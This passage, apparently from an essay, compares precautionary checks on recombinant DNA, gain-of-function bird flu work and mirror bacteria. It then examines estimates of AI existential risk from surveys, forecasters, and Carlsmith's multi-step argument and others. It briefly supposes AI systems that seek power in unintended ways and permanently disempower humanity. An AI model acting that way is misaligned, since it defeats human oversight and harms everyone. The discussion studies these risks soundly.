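Biologists call DNA joined together from different sources *recombinant DNA*. By 1973 an easier method had brought such experiments within reach of many laboratories. In April 1974 Berg and a small group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and decided to ask the whole field to wait. They published their request that July in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the easier method and were among those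 with most to lose from a pause.

According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the requested moratorium covered only experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, which the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the first voluntary one in the history of science.

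The moratorium lasted until about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with lawyers and journalists present. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the organisers' mandate was to review progress and discuss "appropriate ways to deal with" the hazards. That wording implied that the work would go on in some form. The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

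Nobody at Asilomar could measure the risks, so the participants ranked experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched the containment to the ranking. Low-risk work needed only ordinary good practice, while the riskiest permitted work needed sealed rooms kept at lower air pressure than outside, so that air would leak in rather than out. They added *biological containment*, using bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, should not be done yet.

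In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US agency that funds biomedical research, turned this scheme into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. It began to relax them within about three years, as no evidence of danger appeared. In one test, mice ate bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus and did not catch the virus. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with rules that cover all biohazards, while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

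Biologists still disagree about whether the caution was wise. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. Critics like him thought that scientists had frightened the public with imaginary hazards and taken needless precautions for years. The alarm also drew in politicians, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the work at Harvard. Defenders reply that by policing itself, the field could keep the public's trust and continue its research.

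Decades of safe use suggest that the hazard was small, but nobody knew that in 1974, and a decision to check can be sensible even if the check finds nothing. The pause was a small burden, since it lasted seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment. The critics have a stronger case about the years that followed, because the mouse results came out only in 1979, and earlier tests might have let NIH relax the rules sooner.

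### Bird flu that spreads between mammals

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. The phrase became notorious because of experiments on H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it but seldom spread between people. Two laboratories wanted to know which genetic changes would let it spread among mammals, so that health agencies could watch for those changes in wild viruses. To find out, both made viruses that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

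Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that every mutation in his virus had already appeared in natural strains, though not all in the same one. Fouchier's supporters could therefore argue that the same combination might arise naturally and that it was better to know. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result by a different method. The US government funded both projects.

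The government's biosecurity advisers examined the work only after the viruses existed. They asked the two groups not to publish, fearing that somebody might use the details to build a weapon. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* records that influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in early 2012, and that it lasted more than eight months. The advisers later accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared that year.

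The debate then turned to accidents. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reported that 22 virologists wanted to do similar experiments on another bird flu, H7N9, and that no international rules existed for deciding whether they should. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) proposed a standard from the Nuremberg Code, the rules on human experiments that followed the Nazi doctors' trial. Under this standard, scientists may endanger lives only if the humanitarian benefits outweigh the risks and cannot be obtained more safely. An experiment could fail this test even if an accident were improbable, because a safer study might answer the same question.

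### Two estimates from the same records

The public-health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of past infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, to estimate the risk. They inferred a rate of about two infections per thousand laboratory-years, where a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. Models of outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an epidemic that nobody could contain. Multiplying the two gives a probability of such an epidemic of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

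They thought that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. *Gain-of-Function Research* gives the expected loss as 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The low end looks ten times too high, since 0.01% of 2 million is 200. Even 200 expected deaths per laboratory-year is more than the 120 that Kent calculated for ten years of RHIC. Kent's figure also came from an upper bound, while the 200 is the low end of an estimated range.

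Fouchier started from the same data and concluded that an accident in his laboratory would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. His probability was between 3 million and 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

The difference came from how much he thought the special precautions in his laboratory reduced the risk. If seven safeguards each stop nine accidents out of ten, and each works just as well when the others fail, together they cut the risk by a factor of ten million. But safeguards often fail together. If a worker doesn't report a torn glove, for example, quarantine, early treatment and contact tracing all fail. Anyone claiming such a large reduction needs evidence that the safeguards are independent, which their individual success rates don't provide.

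Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated the risk for a typical high-containment laboratory, whereas Fouchier estimated it for his own. His laboratory may well have been much safer than average, but his figure can't be applied to the next laboratory that copies the experiment. Governments deciding whether to fund a whole line of research need the risk for the field, including its least careful laboratories.

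NIH commissioned another estimate from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance that an accident anywhere in this American research would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four, assuming three-quarters of the work happens abroad, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. At that rate, the total risk over a century would be between 1.6% and 55%, a range wide enough for both supporters and opponents of the research to cite. Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the Gryphon assessment, argued in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017) that the field needed basic research on biosafety.

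### From pauses to a funding ban

In 2014 the White House paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It replaced the pause in 2017 with guidance for reviewing projects case by case, and issued a broader policy in 2024. The Covid-19 pandemic had made the debate far more bitter, because some people believed the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

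The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) went further and barred all federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen easier to transmit, altering which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. For borderline projects, an independent board must first find that the work falls outside the ban. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

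The policy also tries to define which possibilities are worth considering. An experiment "has the potential" for a listed outcome only if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely", a distinction that the black hole argument blurs. The policy gives no number for "non-trivial", so two panels of experts could apply very different thresholds.

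Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed these experiments, welcomed the ban. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he reads it as prohibiting work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Lipsitch, who also wants strict rules, was less satisfied and told a reporter that the policy might prove either too loose or too strict (虎嗅网, a Chinese news site, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to deter all research on infectious disease.

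Events after the 2025 order partly support their worry. 虎嗅网 reports that agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They also halted some antibody research. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other experts said the new restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A safety rule can also lead to deaths if it delays a vaccine or a drug. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective, published criteria for what counts as dangerous, which would at least let researchers know in advance whether their work meets them.

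Agencies have until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and the suspensions continue until the new system is working. Even then, the ban will not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, because banning such research would require a new law. It also permits purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign person or institution on a government list of concern takes part.

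### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called *chirality*. Living things use only one form of their main building blocks. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA of right-handed nucleotides. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite form. Scientists might eventually build one, but evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of these molecules together.

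In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) assessed what would follow from creating mirror bacteria. The 38 scientists included immunologists, ecologists, biosecurity specialists and leading synthetic biologists, some of whom had long hoped to create such bacteria themselves. Most were sceptical about the danger at first, but the group ended up recommending that nobody make them.

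The concern about mirror bacteria starts with how immune systems recognise invaders. Immune cells detect bacteria through molecules that fit together by shape, as a glove fits one hand. To make antibodies, the body usually has to cut foreign proteins into pieces and display them, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist the cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might enter the same way and keep multiplying. The same argument applies to invertebrates and plants, though with less evidence.

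Mirror bacteria might also have few natural enemies. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in them, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. They would still need food, and much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. But *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so its mirror version could too, and many environments contain enough of these nutrients. In the worst case that Adamala and colleagues could not rule out, mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

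Containment like Asilomar's did not reassure the group. Engineers could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but the bacteria might evolve to live without it, and anyone who had such a strain could remove the safeguard fairly easily. New antibiotics might save some patients and crops but could not protect whole ecosystems. The group also found that mirror bacteria offered few benefits that safer methods could not provide.

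Adamala and colleagues therefore asked governments to ban research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making certain key components, such as a complete mirror genome. They proposed no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and may make good drugs. They judged that building a mirror cell was at least a decade away and would take large investments.

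Dissenters have mostly questioned how certain the danger is and whether to ban the work already. British science advisers noted that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells, as kz24.news reports in *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Adamala and colleagues had partly anticipated this, arguing that a microbe facing almost no immune response might not need special tools for infection because it could enter through ordinary cuts and leaks. Nobody has tested this in a whole organism, which would require making a mirror bacterium. Researchers can test parts of the argument by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, as the group recommended.

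The group would also put the burden of proof on those who want to create mirror life, permitting it only if compelling evidence showed that it was safe. That standard would be impossible to apply to all new science, but it is more reasonable here because the possible harm is irreversible and little of value depends on success.

*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, who told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Think Global Health describes a joint statement by researchers, funders and policymakers against creating it without convincing proof that it is safe, and argues that scientists' self-restraint will not be enough. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026, and specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss rules.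 The American funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror organisms, though only in a footnote. No government has yet passed a law against making them.

### How the three checks compare

| | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | A colleague, then leading researchers in the field | Government advisers and outside scientists | Researchers in the field and outside specialists |
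| Who answered | The Asilomar participants, then NIH | Virologists, their critics, consultants and the White House | The 38 scientists, with governments still responding |
| Evidence before the hazard existed | Very little; animal tests came later | Records of ordinary laboratory infections | Experiments on mirror molecules, and known biology |
| Cost of the check | Seven months' delay for some experiments, then years of containment | Repeated pauses, and 40 projects suspended in 2025 | A distant goal with few benefits of its own |
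| Power to stop the work | A voluntary pause that everyone observed, then funding conditions | Voluntary and funding pauses, then a federal funding ban | Voluntary restraint and a US federal funding ban |

Mirror life comes closest to passing the research-community test, because people who had wanted to create it examined that goal while it was still far off and published reasons that others could dispute. The influenza researchers had the hardest time because, when anyone outside their laboratories first seriously examined the risk, the viruses already existed, careers and grants depended on the work, and each side had a reason to distrust the other's numbers.

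Timing is only part of the explanation, though. Biologists lost little by giving up mirror bacteria because they could still make mirror drugs by other means. Researchers expected far more from recombinant DNA, and they paused for months but never considered giving it up. People also expect enormous benefits from AI, and many are eager to continue. But AI lacks the small community that helped Berg's group, in which scientists mostly knew each other and relied on the same few public funders. Private companies pay for much of the most advanced AI research, so a ban on federal funding like the one for dangerous pathogens would not affect most of that work.

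## Estimating the probability, and the chance that the estimate is wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby started from records of laboratory infections when they estimated the risk from bird flu research. No comparable records exist for superintelligent machines, so the figures for AI come either from asking experts and forecasters or from breaking a catastrophe into steps and judging the probability of each. Estimates vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero.

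### A survey that did not ask about danger

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, set out to show that experts were not worried. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a professional association sent 193 of its fellows a one-question survey on his behalf, asking when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and he wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that few of the people who should know considered AI a threat to humanity.

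In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same answers could have produced the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

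They preferred an earlier survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers how human-level AI would affect humanity. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That isn't a probability of catastrophe either, since mass unemployment might count as bad on balance. Etzioni answered that claims about AI risk should rest on data. Nobody had disputed this, and his own data were about dates rather than risk.

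### What AI researchers say

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, respondents must assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In a more direct question, they estimate the probability that future progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness.

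*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the survey results for 2022 and 2023 and compares them with 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which another team asked the first question. AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is its announcement of the survey, and a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main figures.

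| Survey | People | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 in the whole survey | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | |
| 2019 (another team) | 524 in the whole survey | Extremely bad outcome | 2% | |
| Summer 2022 | 559 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 14% |
| October 2023 | 2,704 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 9% |
| October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
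| December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |

The rows before 2023 show what these researchers thought before most of them had seen a system like ChatGPT. Even the newest answers were almost two years old when AI Impacts published them.

The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the last two surveys, but opinion moved much less than that. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when a few people change their minds. Across all three versions of AI Impacts' extinction question, roughly 47% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. That small shift was enough to move the median.

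The wording also affects the answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, prints all three questions, which AI Impacts gave to different random groups. Of those asked about "future AI advances" in general, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. Of those asked about human inability to control advanced AI, 51% did, and their median was 10%. But extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI advances in general, which includes it. Some of the gap may be due to chance, but naming a cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine.

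Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. Grace defends her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and some of the answers to the 2023 survey also suggest that the sample was not full of alarmists. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% said that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Portfolio adds that AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

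A harder problem is whether AI researchers are the right people to ask. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may have no special skill at forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had encountered few of the basic ideas of AI safety. AI researchers' answers are good evidence that people who know the technology do not generally consider the risk negligible, but poor evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 2% or 30%.

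### What forecasters say

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included *superforecasters*, people who have done unusually well at predicting events such as elections and wars. Grace and colleagues report the median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk.

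Superforecasters have a track record in forecasting that most AI researchers lack, but it comes from questions that are settled within a few years. They have also underestimated AI progress. In the same tournament, they gave about a 2% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9%. Systems from two companies reached it in July 2025. Forecasters who were wrong about the speed of AI progress could still be right about extinction, though the two questions are related.

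Experts gave higher estimates of catastrophic risk when asked to assume faster AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates that the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts gave between May and June 2026. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work.

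These forecasts are conditional, so combining them into a single number requires an estimate of how likely each kind of progress is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and treats everything else as slow, gets 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Someone who gives it a 50% chance gets 6%. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and people can check forecasts of that sooner.

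The definition of disaster matters just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned in late 2025, thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. Catastrophic outcomes here included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so this result is less alarming than it sounds beside the tournament's.

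Some figures in the news come from individuals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, estimated that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10% (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates, including roughly 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who set no date, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the systems well, but journalists hear mostly from those who feel strongly enough to speak. Similar selection can affect a whole audience. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was around 50% before anyone on stage had spoken (*Views on AI Existential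 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)).

### Multiplying the steps to disaster

A probability on its own doesn't show the reasoning behind it. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to show his reasoning by splitting one route to catastrophe into six premises. He estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

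| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a realistic cost, powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some flawed systems do seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
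| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's answer was therefore about 5%. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The table shows people where they disagree. LeCun, who thinks that builders will add safeguards to AI as naturally as carmakers fit brakes, would put the third premise far below 40%. Someone who puts it at 80% and agrees with Carlsmith about everything else doubles the total to 10%. Other researchers who reviewed the report gave totals from far below 1% to more than 70%.

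The method is easy to misuse because each probability must assume that the earlier premises are true, which can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose someone judges the third, fourth and fifth premises separately and gives each 20%, because each sounds unlikely in today's world. The product is 0.8%. But in a world where the third premise is true and safe systems are much harder to build, dangerous ones are more likely to get out and to keep spreading. If the fourth and fifth premises each deserve 60% in that world, the product is 7.2%, nine times as large.

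Almost any story will look improbable if it has enough steps, because most people are reluctant to call anything 99% certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Carlsmith's total also covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out misuse, for example, so it would be too low as an estimate for all AI catastrophes even if every step's probability were right.

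### Counting the ways to survive

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne approached the problem from the other end in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and there are four broad ways in which that could happen:

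1. Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. People ban the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the probability is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Each story faces its own difficulties. For example, a ban has to hold among rival countries, and detection has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist.

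Like Carlsmith's calculation, this one multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go wrong, but a person answers a different question at each step. A cautious person may say there is a 60% chance that a premise in an argument for doom is true. Six answers like that give 0.6⁶, or about 5%. The same person may cautiously say that a particular plan for saving humanity has a 25% chance of working, which leaves a 75% chance that it fails. Four answers like that give 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The second total is more than six times the first, even though none of the individual answers looks extreme.

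Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects disaster, used a third framing in 2022. He argued that humanity has to clear several hurdles and that failing at any one would ruin it. If there are four hurdles and an even chance of clearing each, the probability of survival is 6%. So a person who answers "fifty-fifty" to everything would put the risk of disaster at 1.6% with six premises for disaster, 6% with four survival stories and 94% with four hurdles.

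The choice between the last two is partly a question of fact. If good oversight can make up for an AI with bad goals, then one working safeguard may be enough. But if humanity needs all of oversight, good goals and cooperation between countries, the failure of any one is enough for catastrophe. Nobody knows which description fits superintelligence better, and people who give a total probability seldom say which they have assumed.

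Anyone can check an answer from one framing against another. The cautious person who got 5% from six premises must also accept a 95% chance that something saves humanity. If each of the four survival stories has the same chance of succeeding when the earlier ones have failed, that chance must be about 54%. Someone who finds that far too optimistic has to revise one set of answers.

### Are such numbers too unreliable to use?

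Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but superintelligence has none, and people disagree about what resembles it. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of motion to predict an asteroid's path, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting figures as little more than feelings expressed as numbers.

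They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps. Testing whether someone can tell a 1% risk from a much smaller one takes a great many comparable cases. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did. Forecasting tournaments mostly score people on much more common events, and no one could score a correct forecast of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments for months, and the two groups' estimates still ended far apart.

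The physicist Michael Nielsen also distrusts these numbers, even though he takes the danger from superintelligence seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, partly agrees. Asked about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% did not seem unreasonable (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

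Price replies that people who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts because they have nothing better. They also cannot avoid choosing, since doing nothing is a choice. A government that declines to act on a 5% risk because the estimate is unreliable still behaves as if the risk were low enough to leave alone.

The critique also applies to sceptics. If nobody can tell whether the probability is 1% or 10%, nobody can tell that it is one in a billion either. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't base a costly restriction on one survey median, and the effects of wording and framing support them. But they have shown only that the probability is uncertain, which doesn't mean it is low.

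People who worry about AI can exploit this. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone makes an implausible claim, offers little evidence for it, and then says that it surely deserves at least some nontrivial probability. Thorstad wants a rigorous argument first, which is fair, since by the reasoning that "you can't rule it out", the black hole beside the Earth would also get a few per cent. But people disagree about which claims start out implausible. Some find it extraordinary that machines might take control from humanity, and others that humans could keep control of something much more intelligent than themselves.

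### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a sceptic does produce an argument that the probability of AI catastrophe is one in a billion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* why nobody should simply adopt that figure. The argument gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument is sound, and it might not be. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

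P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first term of the sum covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is flawed.

Take a claimed risk of one in a billion, and suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, suppose the risk is one in a thousand. Then:

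- sound argument: 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under 1 in a billion
- flawed argument: 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million
- total: just over 1 in a million

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total, which would still be about one in a million even if the original figure were zero.

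The chance that an argument has a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error should be higher. The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of an argument. One of the safety calculations for the Brookhaven collider had about 30 steps, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

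An estimate can be wrong for three reasons. People may get the *calculation* wrong, as when a Mars probe was lost because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. They may use a *model* that leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Or the background *theory* may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, and repeating his sums would not have revealed the error, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay kept heating the Earth.

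The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. The formula requires this number but does not supply it, and the value used is usually a guess. With the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, a 1-in-10 risk after failure gives a total of about 1 in 10,000, while a one-in-a-million risk gives only 2 in a billion.

This is also why the formula does not make the black hole beside the Earth worrying. Even if physicists were mistaken about how black holes form, the other planets have survived for billions of years, so the risk would still be tiny. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that their reasoning does not forbid dropping a pencil, because a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. AI differs in that there is a proposed route to disaster, and the sceptic has no second body of evidence comparable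 to the planets' survival.

Critics can apply the formula to its inventors' own argument, which may also be mistaken. Ord and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, a 90% chance that they are wrong and that the estimate of one in a billion should be taken at face value. The remaining 10% chance that they are right still raises the probability to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate.

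### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford, for example, relied on a flawed model when he confidently dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. His reasoning was sound for the methods he knew. Nearly all the charged particles that physicists fired at atoms to split them missed or bounced off, so the process used far more energy than it released. But James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them, and Szilard realised that if each one that struck a nucleus released two more, a chain reaction could sustain itself. He did not yet know of an element that would do this. After fission was discovered in 1938, physicists found that uranium would, and the first reactor ran in December 1942.

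Suppose someone in Rutherford's audience had taken his argument to mean that atomic energy had a one-in-a-million chance of arriving within ten years. If they had also allowed a 1-in-10 chance that Rutherford had overlooked a method, and a 1-in-10 chance that somebody would then make it work in time, their estimate would have been about 1%. That is still low, but it is ten thousand times higher than one in a million, and would have been a reason to keep reading the physics journals.

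People remember Rutherford's dismissal because he was wrong, just as they remember the *Challenger* because it failed. Experts have also dismissed perpetual-motion machines for centuries and been right every time. A perpetual-motion machine would break laws that physicists have tested in many other ways, whereas Rutherford was judging the limits of current technique. LeCun's view that large language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence is more like Rutherford's claim, because it concerns what a method can do and what researchers might invent next.

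### The formula and predictions of doom

The chance that an argument is flawed also weakens confident predictions of catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe is 99% likely if an argument is sound and 5% likely if it is flawed, and there is a 20% chance that it is flawed. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 80%. If the chance of a flaw is 50%, the overall probability falls to 52%.

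Anyone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 99% has to be extremely confident in the argument for it. Even if catastrophe is certain when the argument is sound, and has a 5% chance when it is flawed, the chance of a flaw can be no more than about 1 in 95. Arguments about the behaviour of superintelligent machines involve many steps, and there is no tested theory or existing superintelligent machine to check them against, so it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident in one.

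To keep the total risk at or below one in a million, the confident sceptic needs to be surer still that the argument is sound. With the same 5% risk if the argument fails, the chance of a flaw must be below 1 in 50,000. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives a similar example from politics, in which a model built from polls gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning an election. Nobody should believe that the challenger's chance is really one in a billion, because the model is much more likely than that to be wrong.

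Moderate estimates hold up better under this correction. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the argument behind Carlsmith's original 5% estimate is seriously flawed. If the risk in that case is 2%, the total is 4.1%, and if it is 20%, the total is 9.5%. This does not show that 5% is right, since the 2% and 20% are also guesses. But the sceptic's one in a billion and the pessimist's 99% both require a far more reliable argument than either side has produced.

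### Making an estimate more reliable

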